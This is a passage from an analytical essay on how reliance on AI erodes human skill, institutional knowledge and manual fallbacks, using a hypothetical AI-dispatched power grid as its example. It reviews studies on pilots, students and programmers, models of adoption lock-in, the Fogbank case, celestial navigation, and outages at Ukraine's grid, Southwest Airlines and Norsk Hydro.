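Pilots have worked with extensive automation for decades, so they offer evidence about its longer-term effects on skill. Casner, Geven and colleagues (*The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, 2014) asked 16 airline pilots to fly a Boeing 747 simulator with different amounts of automation. The pilots could mostly still scan the instruments and control the aircraft by hand, even if they said they rarely practised. They had more trouble with the thinking that manual flight requires, such as keeping track of their position without a map display, working out the next navigation step and recognising a failed instrument.

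Manual skills can fade too. In *Flying the Needles*, Haslbeck and Hoermann (2016) had 126 airline pilots fly a precision approach by hand in a simulator. Long-haul pilots, who make far fewer landings, flew less accurately than short-haul pilots. Recent practice predicted performance better than total flying experience did.

Neither study measured the same pilots before and after they came to rely on automation, and long-haul and short-haul pilots may differ in other ways. The first result is more worrying for the grid, because a dispatcher's job is largely to keep a picture of the system in mind and work out what to do next. A dispatcher could lose this ability and still operate the console competently.

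### Skills that people never acquire

The strongest experiments concern learners. *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani et al., 2025) reports a field experiment with nearly 1,000 high-school mathematics students in Turkey. Some students practised with an ordinary chatbot based on GPT-4, some with a version that gave teacher-designed hints instead of answers, and some with only their usual books and notes. The ordinary chatbot raised practice scores by 48%, and the hint-giving version raised them by 127%. All the students then took an exam without AI. Those who had used the ordinary chatbot scored 17% worse than those who had practised without AI, while those who had used the hint-giving version scored about the same.

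The experiment shows that help during practice can prevent learning, and that the design of the help matters. It does not show that people lose skills they already had, because the exam covered material the students had only just practised. The tutor result is less encouraging than it first appears, because students did much better in practice but not measurably better in the exam.

Shen and Tamkin (2026) found something similar among working programmers in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*. They asked 52 programmers, most early in their careers, to complete tasks with a Python library that was new to them, and randomly gave half of them an AI assistant. On a later quiz taken without AI, the assisted group averaged 50% and the others 67%. The assistant did not make people significantly faster at the tasks. Participants who asked it for explanations did better on the quiz than those who had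 it write the code, but participants chose how to use it, so the two groups may have differed in other ways. *(Im)Paired Programming* (2026) also reports that coding agents improve productivity but harm understanding.

AI use can quickly affect how well people perform without it. In *Modeling the Coevolution of Human Skills and AI Adoption*, Frigerio, Caruso and colleagues (2026) describe randomised experiments by Liu and colleagues in which AI improved people's performance in mathematical reasoning and reading comprehension, but could make them do worse when they continued alone. Frigerio and colleagues caution that these results do not establish a lasting loss of skill. They also describe decision-making experiments in which people learned from AI explanations if they had to reach their own decision, but learned less if the AI simply recommended one.

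Training with AI can also go well. In *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025) found that endoscopists who had trained with AI later performed colonoscopies with better quality measures than those who had trained conventionally. The study was retrospective and included only six doctors, so individual talent could explain the difference.

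For the grid, new dispatchers failing to learn may become a larger problem than current ones losing their skill, because experts retire. A region could preserve the skill of every dispatcher it had in year one and still have no one to replace them. Whether it has replacements depends on its training pipeline as well as on how each person learns.

### Lambiotte's model of adoption and return

Lambiotte (2026), in *Skill erosion, individual memory and the reversibility of AI adoption*, uses a mathematical model to explore what happens when a whole profession takes up AI over several years, which an experiment lasting a few months can't show. Everyone in the model does the same task and chooses whether to do it alone or with AI.

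The value of work done alone equals the person's skill, s, which runs from 0 for no skill to 1 for a full expert. Work done with AI has value b, whatever the user's skill. If b is 0.6, AI-assisted work is worth 60% as much as an expert's work, and if b is above 1, it is worth more than any person can produce alone. A fuller version of the model subtracts a penalty from b as more people use AI, because similar outputs are less original.

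People who work alone gain skill, s, at the rate λ(1 − s), which slows as they approach full expertise (s = 1). People who use AI lose skill at the rate λs. One unit of time is how long a person goes, on average, before reconsidering how to work, and λ is 0.2 by default. At that value, a person with no skill who starts working alone reaches 0.5 after about 3.5 units, and an expert who starts using AI falls to 0.5 in the same time.

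When people reconsider, they look at one randomly chosen peer. If that peer works the other way, they copy the peer with probability

½ + 0.4 × (peer's payoff − own payoff)

When b is 0.6, an AI user who meets a full expert switches with probability 0.66, while an expert who meets an AI user switches with probability 0.34. People compare their current earnings with their peers' and do not work out what they would earn after switching. An AI user who copies an expert has only their own skill to rely on, and that skill may have fallen to almost nothing.

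If x is the share of people who use AI and m is the average skill of those who don't, these rules give

rate of change of x = 0.8 × x(1 − x)(b − m)

Adoption therefore grows when AI-assisted work is worth more than the average unaided work people can see around them, and shrinks when it is worth less.

### The two thresholds

In a hypothetical population of experts with one AI user, each expert earns 1 and the AI user earns b. If b is below 1, the AI user is more likely to copy an expert than an expert is to copy the AI user, so AI use dies out. If b is above 1, AI use spreads, so the adoption threshold is b = 1.

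Lambiotte considers a case in which everyone has used AI for a long time and one person, the "holdout", goes back to working alone. The holdout starts with no skill and earns almost nothing. Practice restores the skill and makes the holdout a more attractive example, but the holdout may give up and return to AI at any time. Anyone the holdout persuades also starts with no skill. Working alone can spread only if each holdout persuades, on average, more than one other person before giving up.

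Whether this happens depends on the holdout's average skill over the whole spell working alone. The holdout persuades more than one person if that average is above b, and fewer than one if it is below. A rough calculation shows why the threshold is so low. If payoffs hardly affected people's choices, a holdout would give up after about two units of time on average. With λ at 0.2, average skill over such spells is 0.2/(0.2 + 0.5), or about 0.29. In the model, payoffs do matter and the least skilled holdouts tend to give up first, which raises the average. The exact threshold of return is 0.32.

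When b is between 0.32 and 1, a population of experts stays expert and a population of AI users stays dependent. Suppose AI improves until b reaches 1.1, everyone adopts it, and a price rise then lowers b to 0.6. The population stays dependent, even though experts would not have adopted AI at 0.6. Hysteresis is the persistence of a change after its cause has gone, and it occurs here because the threshold for giving up AI (0.32) is lower than the threshold for adopting it (1). If skill did not erode, everyone would keep a skill of 1 and both thresholds would be 1. Avinash Dixit described a similar pattern in business investment, with sunk costs in place of lost skill.

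If people relearn twice as fast, the threshold of return rises to 0.49, so a smaller fall in the value of AI is enough to start a return. The speed of erosion doesn't affect the threshold, because by the time everybody depends on AI, everybody's skill has already fallen to zero, whether this took a month or ten years. From then on, a return depends on how much a holdout can relearn before giving up. Lambiotte tested this in simulations that placed 20 holdouts among 10,000 AI users. In the default case, the holdouts' chance of turning the population around fell to zero as b rose from 0.30 to 0.34, and quadrupling the speed of erosion made no difference.

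The faster skills erode, the lower the level of adoption at which a population tips into dependence. With b at 0.6, the tipping point is 71% adoption at half the default erosion speed, 59% at the default speed, and 48% at twice that speed. These figures apply to populations whose skills have had time to adjust to the way they work.

A month earlier, Frigerio and colleagues had published a closely related model, developed independently of Lambiotte's. Their main example includes the loss of originality as AI use spreads, along with occasional spontaneous switching. Adoption jumps when the benefit of AI slowly rises to about 0.925, then stays high until the benefit falls to about 0.325. The 0.325 figure is close to Lambiotte's 0.32 only by coincidence. It comes from a simplified version in which everybody has the population's average skill, and people stop using AI mainly because AI-assisted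 work has lost originality. More diverse AI outputs reduce that loss, so Frigerio and colleagues found that they can make widespread adoption harder to reverse.

### Who holds the skill

Two populations with the same share of AI users and the same average skill can end up in opposite states. In one set of Lambiotte's simulations, 70% of people used AI at the start, and average skill and b were both 0.6. The whole population went back to working alone if a large share of the non-users were skilled, but everybody ended up using AI if AI users held most of the skill.

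A non-user's skill counts for more than an AI user's because people imitate what they can see. A non-user's skill shows in their work, while an AI user's skill stays hidden until they work without AI again, and it erodes in the meantime. Lambiotte estimated the difference from the boundary between the two outcomes. Along that boundary, raising the average skill of AI users by 0.1 had the same effect as raising the average skill of non-users by 0.08. But there were more than twice as many AI users, so raising their average by the same amount took more than twice as much skill in total. Allowing for group size, a unit of skill held by a non-user counted about 2.9 times as much as one held by an AI user.

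A region that counted qualified dispatchers would miss this distinction. Ten people who run shifts by hand and ten who supervise the AI might hold the same certificates, but in the model the first ten do far more to keep a return possible. The ratio also depends on how fast skills erode. At twice the rate, a unit of an AI user's skill has only about a fifth of the influence of a unit of a non-user's.

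### A temporary advantage

Lambiotte also tested whether a temporary advantage for AI, such as a period of low prices, could lock a population in. In this test, each time people reconsidered their way of working, they had a 2% chance of choosing one at random. With these random choices, both states can last only between 0.48 and 0.82, a narrower range than without them.

The simulations began with nearly everyone working alone and b at 0.6. Lambiotte then raised b to 1.2 and later lowered it back to 0.6. When the increase lasted 15 units of time, none of the 20 simulated populations stayed dependent on AI. At 16 units, 30% did, and at 17 or more, all did. If people reconsidered once a week, 16 units would be about four months.

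An increase has to last long enough for AI use to spread from a small minority and for the new users to lose their skill. When skills eroded at a quarter of the default speed, the critical duration rose from 16 units to 37, and at four times the default speed it fell to 11. A supplier that offered its system cheaply for an introductory period could create this dependence without intending to, because each person would be copying a colleague who was doing better.

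### When AI outperforms every expert

The thresholds imply that if AI does a job better than any person can (b above 1), a return to working without AI cannot spread by imitation, however fast people relearn. Even a holdout who regains full skill earns less than the AI users, so holdouts go back to AI faster than they persuade others to leave it. Random choices would keep a few people working without AI, but the practice would not spread.

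In the fuller version of the model, some people can keep working alone even when b is above 1, if AI-assisted work loses enough value as more people use AI. In the default case, this happens only if widespread use lowers the value of AI-assisted work by more than 0.68, over two-thirds of the value of an expert's work. Such a drop might happen in fields that reward originality, but it seems less relevant to dispatching power plants, where an unusual schedule earns nothing extra.

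A population that wanted to leave a superior AI system would therefore need a collective decision, such as a rule that reserves some work for people, a payment for unaided work, or a general shutdown. It could have good reason to leave if, for example, the AI dispatcher outperformed every human crew on an ordinary day but carried a small risk of a catastrophic fault. People in the model compare only their current payoffs, so they ignore dangers that haven't yet materialised and benefits they would all share if everyone left together. Lambiotte names forward-looking decisions as a natural extension of the model.

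If a shutdown forced everyone to work alone, a completely unskilled population would regain 90% of full skill in about 12 units of time under the default settings, or 12 weeks if people reconsider weekly. In this model, people stay unskilled because they have no reason to start relearning, not because relearning takes very long.

Lambiotte did not calibrate the model against data, so the weeks are only illustrative. The thresholds also change with the imitation rule. The basic model assumes that a user's own skill adds nothing to AI-assisted work. When Lambiotte let skill improve AI-assisted work, the range of b in which a population could get stuck became much narrower, shrinking from 0.24 to 0.05 in the most favourable case. A profession whose members need their own expertise to use AI well may therefore be less prone to lock-in.

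### Would recovery take centuries?

A model from March 2026 gives a much darker picture. Park, Kim and Han (2026), in *The enrichment paradox*, track the average human capability, H, and the share of tasks that people delegate to AI, D. Capability changes according to

dH/dt = α(H + ε)(1 − H)(1 − D) − βHD

The first term is learning, at rate α (0.05 in the baseline), and the second is forgetting, at rate β. The small parameter ε, normally 0.01, allows people with no skill to learn through education or training. People delegate more when the AI is more capable than they are, and when others delegate too.

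In simulations, people's average capability falls from 0.59 to 0.16 as the AI's capability rises from 0.85 to 0.90, where 1 is the level of a human expert. Park and colleagues acknowledge that this threshold of about 0.85 follows from the structure of their equations and that nobody has observed it. The equations also have no threshold for recovery like Lambiotte's. Once people's capability has fallen to zero and they delegate everything, that state is stable for any AI with some capability, because the equations model only the average person, so nobody can regain skill before the others.

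Park and colleagues write that a society that delegated for a decade would need centuries of AI-free practice to recover. This can be checked against their own equation, in which capability takes about 92 units of time to rise from 0 to 0.5 with D at zero and the baseline settings. Their supplement gives about 2,000 units for the same recovery. That figure is 1/(αε), which reflects the slow initial rate of learning and ignores that learning speeds up as capability grows. Another part of the paper gives 78 units, which matches a start from 0.01.

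Whether 92 units amounts to centuries depends on the length of a unit: it is less than two years if a unit is a week, and less than eight if it is a month. The claim comes closest to holding if α is 0.013, the value Park and colleagues estimated from national scores in PISA, an international test of 15-year-olds. This gives about 350 years if a unit is a year. But that estimate reflects how the maths scores of successive groups of students changed as internet use spread in 15 countries, so it does not measure how fast anyone relearns a skill.

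Much of the slowness comes from the assumption that people need existing capability in order to learn. In Lambiotte's model, by contrast, a person with no skill learns fastest. With the same learning rate of 0.05 in both equations, and no AI use, recovery takes the following number of time units:

| Recovery of skill | Lambiotte's learning rule | Park and colleagues' learning rule |
|---|---|---|
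| From 0 to 0.5 | 14 | 92 |
| From 0 to 0.9 | 46 | 135 |
| From 0.3 to 0.9 | 39 | 60 |

The two rules differ most when skill starts at zero. Park and colleagues defend theirs with the example that nobody can learn calculus without algebra. This is reasonable, but beginners have teachers, and when ε rises to 0.25, recovery takes 28 units instead of 78. Near-permanent loss is therefore most plausible when the teachers, manuals and training programmes have gone too, which is a loss of organisational memory as well as of individual skill.

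A decade of delegation also probably wouldn't eliminate a skill entirely. Ten years of complete delegation would leave 79% of the original skill at the forgetting rate that Park and colleagues fitted to pilots, and would leave about 30% at the rate they fitted to drivers who use satellite navigation. Only their faster rates, such as the one for colonoscopy, would leave almost nothing.

Those fitted rates are poorly supported. For colonoscopy, Park and colleagues attribute the whole Polish drop to lost skill and assume full delegation to AI during the period, although the doctors did almost half of their examinations without it. For pilots, they treat a 38% failure rate on certain tasks as a 38% loss of skill. For drivers, they infer a 30% decline from a correlation between satellite navigation use and worsening spatial memory, which does not show how large the decline is. They also say that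 the students in Bastani's tutor group recovered fully, but that group had shown no loss.

### How fast professionals relearn

None of these studies measured how long experts took to regain a skill they had lost through reliance on AI. Budzyń and colleagues measured the Polish doctors while they were still using AI on other days. The Norwegian trial continued after the AI was gone, but its experienced doctors had shown no clear loss of skill, so there was no recovery to measure. The pilot studies tested people without retraining them, and the experiments with students and programmers measured learning soon after practice.

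Relearning speed determines the threshold of return in Lambiotte's model, but Lambiotte had to assume a value for it. Frigerio and colleagues cite earlier work that implies half-lives of weeks to months for unused cognitive skills, but those figures describe how fast people forget a skill, not how fast they relearn it. People may regain an old skill faster than they first learned it, in which case both models would be too pessimistic about experts who have only recently stopped practising. This would not apply to people who learned the job with AI from the start, because they have no old skill to regain.

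Budzyń and colleagues call for randomised crossover trials, in which people work with and without AI in a random order. Such a trial could measure how long skills take to recover if researchers kept testing people after withdrawing the AI until their performance levelled off. It would also need to cover more of the job than existing studies do. The colonoscopy tools only mark spots on a screen, while the doctor still handles the instrument and decides what to remove. An AI dispatcher takes over the whole job, including rare emergencies that even an experienced crew may see only once in several years.

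The region's contract allows six months' notice, which could be enough time to retrain dispatchers who are out of practice if they need three months to return to their old standard. If they need two years, the region would have to start retraining them long before it knew that it wanted to leave.

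## Loss of institutional knowledge

Retraining dispatchers requires somebody to train them and a working organisation for them to join. The old manuals are not enough, because they were written for people who already knew the job. An experienced crew knows things that nobody wrote down because everyone in the room knew them, such as which plant always starts late in cold weather and which alarm they can safely ignore until morning.

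MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995), in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, call this tacit knowledge and describe it as embodied in people, not in words, equations or diagrams. Physics Today's *Learning to build the bomb* quotes their fuller definition, knowledge that "has not been (and perhaps cannot be) formulated explicitly". The bracketed words matter in practice because some unwritten knowledge could be recorded and some perhaps could not. A patient interviewer could write down how a power plant behaves in cold weather in an afternoon, but nobody has managed to write instructions that let a reader ride a bicycle at the first attempt.

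Even specialists sometimes cannot build a technology from written records alone. Dennis, in *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD*, gives the example of the cyclotron, an early particle accelerator that Ernest Lawrence invented at Berkeley. Lawrence's group published many papers on it, yet physicists elsewhere often could not build one without help from one of his former students. When Merle Tuve, one of the best experimental physicists of the 1930s, wanted a cyclotron in Washington, he hired a Berkeley graduate.

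### How organisations lose know-how

An organisation survives retirements if younger staff have worked beside the older ones for long enough. Designers at Los Alamos, the US nuclear weapons laboratory, told MacKenzie and Spinardi that a newcomer needed about five years to become useful and ten to become fully experienced (cited in Buffett, 2013, *Tacit Knowledge Involvement in the Production of Nuclear Weapons*). An employer that stops hiring juniors therefore notices nothing for some time.

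A field can also lose recruits while it still needs them. Buffett describes a steep decline in nuclear science students in Germany after the country decided to phase out nuclear power. Its radiation protection office still needed experts to oversee safety until the last plant closed, but students had little reason to enter a field that was due to end.

The manufacturers of parts also hold know-how. GAO's *Nuclear Weapons* (2009), an audit for the US Congress, describes a plastic in the B61 bomb that the government no longer manufactured. Engineers tried to develop a substitute and failed. In the end they used the original plastic, taken from other B61 bombs that happened to be due for dismantling.

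### Fogbank

The same audit covers the better-known case of Fogbank, the code name for a classified material in some US warheads. These include the W76, which the Navy carries on its Trident II submarine missiles. The Y-12 plant in Tennessee made Fogbank in the 1980s. After production ended, the government dismantled the production facilities, leaving only a pilot plant for small test quantities.

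In 2000 the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the agency in charge of the warheads, began a programme to extend the W76's life and needed Fogbank again. It had kept few records of the process, and almost everyone who knew how to make the material had retired or left. NNSA recognised this as one of the programme's highest risks. It planned to open a new factory two years early so that staff could relearn the process. It also planned to experiment in the pilot plant until then and to look into a substitute.

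GAO found that NNSA carried out none of this properly. The factory, the first new manufacturing facility at Y-12 in 30 years, opened about a year late after disputes over safety rules. For a time, the pilot plant lost its funding to other weapons programmes. NNSA shelved the substitute in 2000, partly because the Navy preferred a material with a record in nuclear tests and partly because NNSA was confident it could repeat what it had done before. In its own review of an earlier warhead, NNSA had warned that the assumption "we did it before so we can do it again" was often wrong.

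In March 2007 NNSA discovered problems with the final batches. It launched an emergency effort called Code Blue but still missed its September deadline, and the first refurbished warhead was a year late.

TWZ's *Fogbank Is Mysterious Material Used In Nukes* recounts an explanation that the laboratory at Los Alamos published in 2009. Staff had reconstructed the process from historical records, and their product was purer than the original. But Fogbank needed one of the old impurities to work. The original purification method had left that impurity in. It subtly changed the material's structure, and a later production step relied on the change. Nobody had documented this, tested for it or controlled it. Once the new team understood the impurity's role, they worked out the right concentration and added it deliberately.

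The original workers apparently did not know about the impurity's role either. If so, interviewing them all before they retired might not have helped, because none of them had the missing knowledge. Keeping the production line running would have preserved the process even though nobody fully understood it. An old control room may likewise have worked partly for reasons that its crew never noticed.

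Recovery took about eight years from the decision to restart production, though only about one from the discovery of the bad batches. The $69 million cost overrun included $22 million to fix production and $23 million for a substitute that NNSA began developing in 2007. The largest share was the $24 million spent keeping the Pantex warhead assembly plant in Texas on standby for a year, which included maintaining its technicians' skills.

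How much of the delay came from lost knowledge is disputed. GAO mostly blamed management, and noted that the delay in opening the factory was almost exactly as long as the delay to the programme. With the full two years of trial production, staff might have found the impurity in time. NNSA denied having forgotten anything. In a statement reproduced in the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *NNSA FAQ on FOGBANK* (2009), it blamed the closure of the original factory, retirements and the ordinary difficulty of starting up complex production. But whether or not NNSA had forgotten anything, the surviving records were not enough, because staff who followed them made the wrong material.

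Nuclear Watch New Mexico's *Curating the Stockpile* points out that people who wanted new warheads had cited lost knowledge as a reason not to rely on refurbishing old ones. The group, which favours disarmament, instead concluded from the recovery that existing programmes could maintain the old warheads perfectly well.

### Could nuclear weapons be uninvented?

Fogbank was one material in a weapon whose design had survived. MacKenzie and Spinardi argued in 1995 that if design itself stopped, and no new generation of designers learned from the old one, nuclear weapons would "in an important (though qualified) sense" have been uninvented. Anyone who wanted them back would have to partly reinvent them.

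In interviews, Los Alamos designers called their work an art and said they could not write down everything it required. They used computer programs to predict explosions, but needed judgement to know which parts of a prediction to trust.

Copying the atomic bomb took longer than inventing it, which suggests that documents alone were not enough. Buffett puts the original American project at 23 months. Soviet spies obtained a detailed description of the American plutonium bomb in June 1945, but the Soviet Union took four more years to test its copy. Britain, whose scientists had worked on parts of the American project, needed five years and ended up plugging gaps in the explosive with PVC tape.

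These comparisons are imperfect. Dennis notes that the Soviet Union had to build an entire nuclear industry, so its four years include building reactors and factories as well as learning skills. He offers a closer comparison in the United States, the Livermore laboratory, founded in 1952. Its designers had all of Los Alamos's written knowledge, but their first two tests failed. Inexperience was not the only difference, since they were also trying new designs and materials.

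Dennis concludes that a lack of tacit knowledge makes a weapons programme slower, costlier and more prone to early failure, but probably doesn't stop it. He also shows that a job can come to need less tacit knowledge. PCR, a method of copying DNA, once depended on a technician with "golden hands", but laboratories now buy a machine that does it. A future bomb-builder with better equipment might likewise need less of what the old designers knew. This helps an organisation that wants to be able to return to something it gave up, but it also leaves the know-how with the company that makes the machine.

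Another objection is that nobody can erase the knowledge of how to make a bomb, as the writer Jonathan Schell argued. Foreign Policy In Focus' *Can the Genie of Nuclear Knowledge Ever Be Put Back* replies that there are many levels of such knowledge, and that making a warhead small and tough enough for a ballistic missile requires far more than the basic idea. Inkstick's *How to Eliminate Nuclear Weapons Part IV* argues instead that technologies disappear because people stop finding them useful, not because they are disinvented. That may be how the decline starts, but it doesn't rule out MacKenzie and Spinardi's point about what happens next. People who stop wanting a technology also stop teaching it, and may then find it slow to bring back.

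Supporters of disarmament would welcome that loss. Ritchie (2023), in *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament*, treats the erosion of tacit knowledge as one part of deliberately unmaking a weapons complex, along with its materials, institutions and meanings. The region with the AI dispatcher is losing knowledge in a similar way without having chosen to. The evidence so far suggests that the region could recover this knowledge, but that it would take closer to the time needed to invent it than the time needed to read a manual.

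### How the US Navy brought back celestial navigation

Some lost skills are much easier to recover. Celestial navigation means working out a ship's position from the angles of the sun, moon and stars above the horizon. The US Naval Academy dropped its course in the late 1990s because satellite navigation had made it seem unnecessary, and the Navy ended the remaining training in the mid-2000s. The Navy later worried that an enemy could jam or hack the satellite system, and it resumed training for ships' navigators around 2011 and for academy students in 2015, as the Capital Gazette, an Annapolis newspaper, reported that year.

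The gap was short enough that many serving officers had learned the method when they were young. The US Merchant Marine Academy had never stopped teaching it and helped with the new curriculum. The Navy also remained a large training organisation, with classrooms, instructors and the authority to order people to attend.

Celestial navigation is a small skill and unusually well documented. A navigator needs a sextant, an accurate clock, an almanac and a set of tables, and the calculation follows fixed steps. Students can immediately check their answer against a satellite position. The Fogbank team had no such easy check because the United States had stopped nuclear testing in 1992.

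The Navy's aim was also modest. The academy's first new lessons took about three hours, enough to explain the method but not to produce a practised navigator, and no ship gave up satellite navigation. Restoring a backup skill while the main system still works is much easier than restoring a whole way of working after the system has gone.

### Entry-level hiring and future experts

The Navy could restart its training because it had never stopped recruiting young officers. Employers that use AI may not keep hiring young workers. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025) used payroll records covering millions of US workers. After accounting for changes affecting each firm as a whole, it found that employment of people aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI, such as software development and customer service, had fallen by 13% relative to the least exposed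 occupations. A revision in November 2025 put the fall at 16%. Employment of older workers in the same occupations held steady or grew.

They suggest that AI may substitute more easily for the book-learning young people bring from university than for the tacit knowledge older colleagues have built up on the job. If so, an employer would have good reason to keep its experts but little reason to train their successors. Lichtinger and Hosseini (2025), in *Generative AI as Seniority-Biased Technological Change*, found a matching pattern in résumés and job advertisements. Junior employment fell at firms that adopted generative AI, mainly because those firms hired fewer people, not because they dismissed more.

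Critics object that such comparisons are difficult because AI arrived around the time that interest rates rose sharply, in 2022, and technology companies were cutting back after hiring heavily during the pandemic. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that the decline persisted when they excluded technology firms and computing jobs, which weakens this explanation but does not rule it out. The Budget Lab at Yale's *Evaluating the Impact of AI on the Labor Market* (2025) found no discernible disruption in the labour market as a whole, with the mix of occupations changing at close to the pace of earlier waves of computing. Both findings may be right, because a drop confined to young people in certain jobs could be too small to show up in that measure.

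Enrolment in computing is also falling. Business Standard (2026), in *Student enrolment in US computer science programmes falls as AI takes jobs*, reported that US undergraduate enrolment in computer and information science fell by more than 12% in autumn 2026. Over two years, undergraduate programmes have lost 18% of their students and graduate programmes 27%.

None of this yet measures a shortage of experts. Computing was one of the fastest-growing subjects until recently, so even after an 18% drop it may have more students than it did a decade ago. Some of those who left may have been drawn by high salaries and would never have stayed in the field. Others may enter the profession later by another route. If hiring stayed 16% lower permanently and nothing else changed, an occupation would eventually have about 16% fewer experts than it otherwise would.

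The figures could also understate the problem, because they measure only how many people have jobs. A junior programmer who still has a job may learn less from it if AI now does the routine work that beginners used to practise on.

A shortage would also arrive late and last a long time. Suppose the region normally takes on two trainee dispatchers a year, who train for five years and then work for 25. It has 50 qualified dispatchers. If it stops hiring for ten years, the number changes as follows:

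| Years since hiring stopped | Qualified dispatchers |
|---|---|
| 5 | 50 |
| 10 | 40 |
| 15 | 30 |
| 30 | 30 |
| 40 | 50 |

For the first five years of the hiring freeze, people already in training replace everyone who retires, so the number of qualified staff stays level and the problem is hidden. The number keeps falling for five years after hiring resumes and doesn't fully recover until year 40. Hiring more than two people a year would speed the recovery, but a reduced crew would then have to teach larger classes while also covering the shifts. If the freeze lasted 30 years, no qualified staff would be left to teach new hires.

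### Can AI keep the knowledge?

An obvious reply is that AI can store what the experts knew and teach it to anyone who asks. Los Alamos National Laboratory is already trying something like this with Terrier, a chatbot that searches more than two million classified documents, most of whose authors have left (*The knowledge issue*, 2026). The laboratory estimated that a person would need about 2,000 years to catalogue and index its eight decades of documents by hand.

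Such a tool is most useful where good records exist but are hard to find. Workers at Rocky Flats, a closed plant in Colorado that made the plutonium cores of warheads, documented every process in detail, and Los Alamos National Laboratory now uses those records. The laboratory has also relied on people with experience at the plant, such as Frank Gibbs, who stayed at Rocky Flats until it closed in 2005 and later joined the laboratory's senior leadership. Gibbs, who retired in 2021, called that manufacturing experience "key" in a laboratory profile.

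AI could also add to the record by interviewing dispatchers before they retire, or by watching them work and asking why they ignored an alarm. That would capture much of what they could explain but never wrote down. Searching the archive would not have revealed why Fogbank needed its impurity, because nobody had recorded the reason, but a capable AI system might have helped chemists find the reason sooner by suggesting experiments.

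Whether any of this helps the region depends on why it wants to leave. If it is replacing one supplier's AI with another's, the new system can use the same archive. If it is going back to human dispatch to save money, the old system can train a crew during the six months' notice. But if the region is leaving because it no longer trusts the system, the lessons may contain the same errors as the dispatching, and a region without its own experts would struggle to spot them. If a trade dispute cuts off the supplier, the region loses both the dispatching and the training at once.

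A separate archive would reduce these risks. The region could keep it on its own computers, run it with a different developer's model, print the essential parts, and have people regularly test the instructions on real equipment. These steps would not protect the region if it left because of a problem common to all advanced AI systems. Reading the archive also would not replace the years of supervised work that designers at Los Alamos needed.

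People may never have had some of the knowledge. No human crew managed the batteries that the region added after the AI took over. Even with a perfect record of what the crew knew in year one, new dispatchers would have to invent a manual method for the batteries or disconnect them.

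## Infrastructure that can no longer run without the system

Even if the region had kept its crew trained and its records complete, the dispatchers would still need working equipment and a grid that a human crew could run. Organisations usually lose these gradually, through decisions that each make sense at the time.

### How a fallback becomes waste

A new system normally starts out running alongside the old one, which catches its mistakes and makes it easy to switch off. Then other systems begin to rely on the new one, as the neighbouring grids did when they started trading on the AI dispatcher's schedules, and output rises beyond what people could manage by hand. The old equipment now sits idle and could no longer carry the load, so accountants can fairly call it a waste of money. Once it is removed, nobody can switch off the new system without stopping the service.

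The United States removed a fallback when it closed Loran-C, a network of radio beacons that let ships and aircraft find their position without satellites. Few people still used it by 2010, when the Coast Guard shut it down to save an estimated $190 million over five years. By then telephone networks, power grids and banks were also using satellite signals to keep precise time. In 2018 Congress passed a law calling for a new ground-based backup for timing within two years, subject to funding, but the deadline passed without one. The Navy could go back to teaching sailors to navigate by sextant, but that would not give telephone networks the precise time they need to stay synchronised.

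When an operation grows too large to run by hand, the loss of the manual option is harder to notice because nobody has to remove anything. In December 2022, a winter storm disrupted Southwest Airlines so badly that its crew-scheduling software could not keep up, and staff tried to match crews to flights by hand. The airline still had schedulers and telephones, but it normally flew thousands of flights a day, and new cancellations kept undoing the schedulers' work. Southwest cancelled 16,900 flights in the last days of the year and recovered only after cutting its schedule to about a third of its normal size for several days.

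The same thing could happen to the region even if its dispatchers lost no skill. A crew that could handle all 200 plants in year one could handle only 4% of the devices once the grid had grown to 5,000. The crew's share of the electricity would be larger, since a power plant produces far more than a battery, but it would still shrink every year.

### Measuring what happens when the system stops

How much harm a shutdown does depends on three quantities: how long users can manage without the service, what share of the normal load the fallback carries, and how long it takes to restore the system. If the fallback carries a share f of the load and restoration takes a time R, then

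lost service = (1 − f) × R

A fallback that carries 90% of the load for 60 days loses the equivalent of six days' full service, while one that carries 40% for a single day loses the equivalent of about 14 hours. A weak fallback may therefore be good enough if repairs are quick, but even a small shortfall adds up over a long repair.

Whether the total is acceptable depends on how long users can wait. A patient on a ventilator can't go without power for the day or so that a household freezer can. If a fallback carries half the load, a grid operator might protect hospitals and rotate blackouts among everyone else, so that few people go without power for longer than they can tolerate. That works only if someone has decided the order in advance and can control the switches.

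### Ukraine, Norsk Hydro and hospitals

On 23 December 2015 attackers struck three Ukrainian electricity distribution companies within half an hour. They had begun studying the companies' networks about six months earlier, according to Hunton's *NERC report highlights lessons learned from Ukraine electric utility cyber attack*. They used legitimate login details to open circuit breakers remotely, cutting power to more than 225,000 customers, as ICS-CERT, the US government's emergency team for industrial control systems, reported. According to an analysis by SANS, a security training body, and E-ISAC, the electricity industry's information-sharing centre, 30 substations lost their connection for three hours.

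Crews restored power within hours by going to substations and closing the breakers by hand. Repairing the automated controls took much longer. Claims Journal (2016) reported that the sites were still running under constraints more than two months later. Most customers lost power for just a few hours, but only because crews could run the grid by hand while the controls were being repaired.

The journalist Kim Zetter explained in *Inside the Cunning, Unprecedented Hack of Ukraine's Power Grid* (2016) that the repairs took so long because the attackers had overwritten the software in devices that passed commands to the breakers, so operators could not control the breakers remotely. She also reported that workers would find it harder to restore power after a similar attack in the US, where the grid is more modern but many companies lack the manual backup that Ukraine had.

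In March 2019, Norsk Hydro, a Norwegian aluminium producer with about 35,000 employees, lost much of its computer network to ransomware, malicious software that locks files until the victim pays. Hydro did not pay, and rebuilt its systems from backups. Its smelters, where metal can solidify in the cells if production stops for several hours, kept running with more manual work. But Hydro reported that output at the plants that press aluminium into shapes for customers was about half of normal in the first days and 70–80% after a week, except in the unit making building systems, which had almost stopped.

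Joe Tidy's BBC report *How a ransomware attack cost one firm £45m* (2019) describes retired workers coming back to help Norsk Hydro run its production lines manually. That option depended on machines that still had manual settings, and on people who remembered how to use them and lived close enough to come in. Hydro might not have had either if the attack had come fifteen years later.

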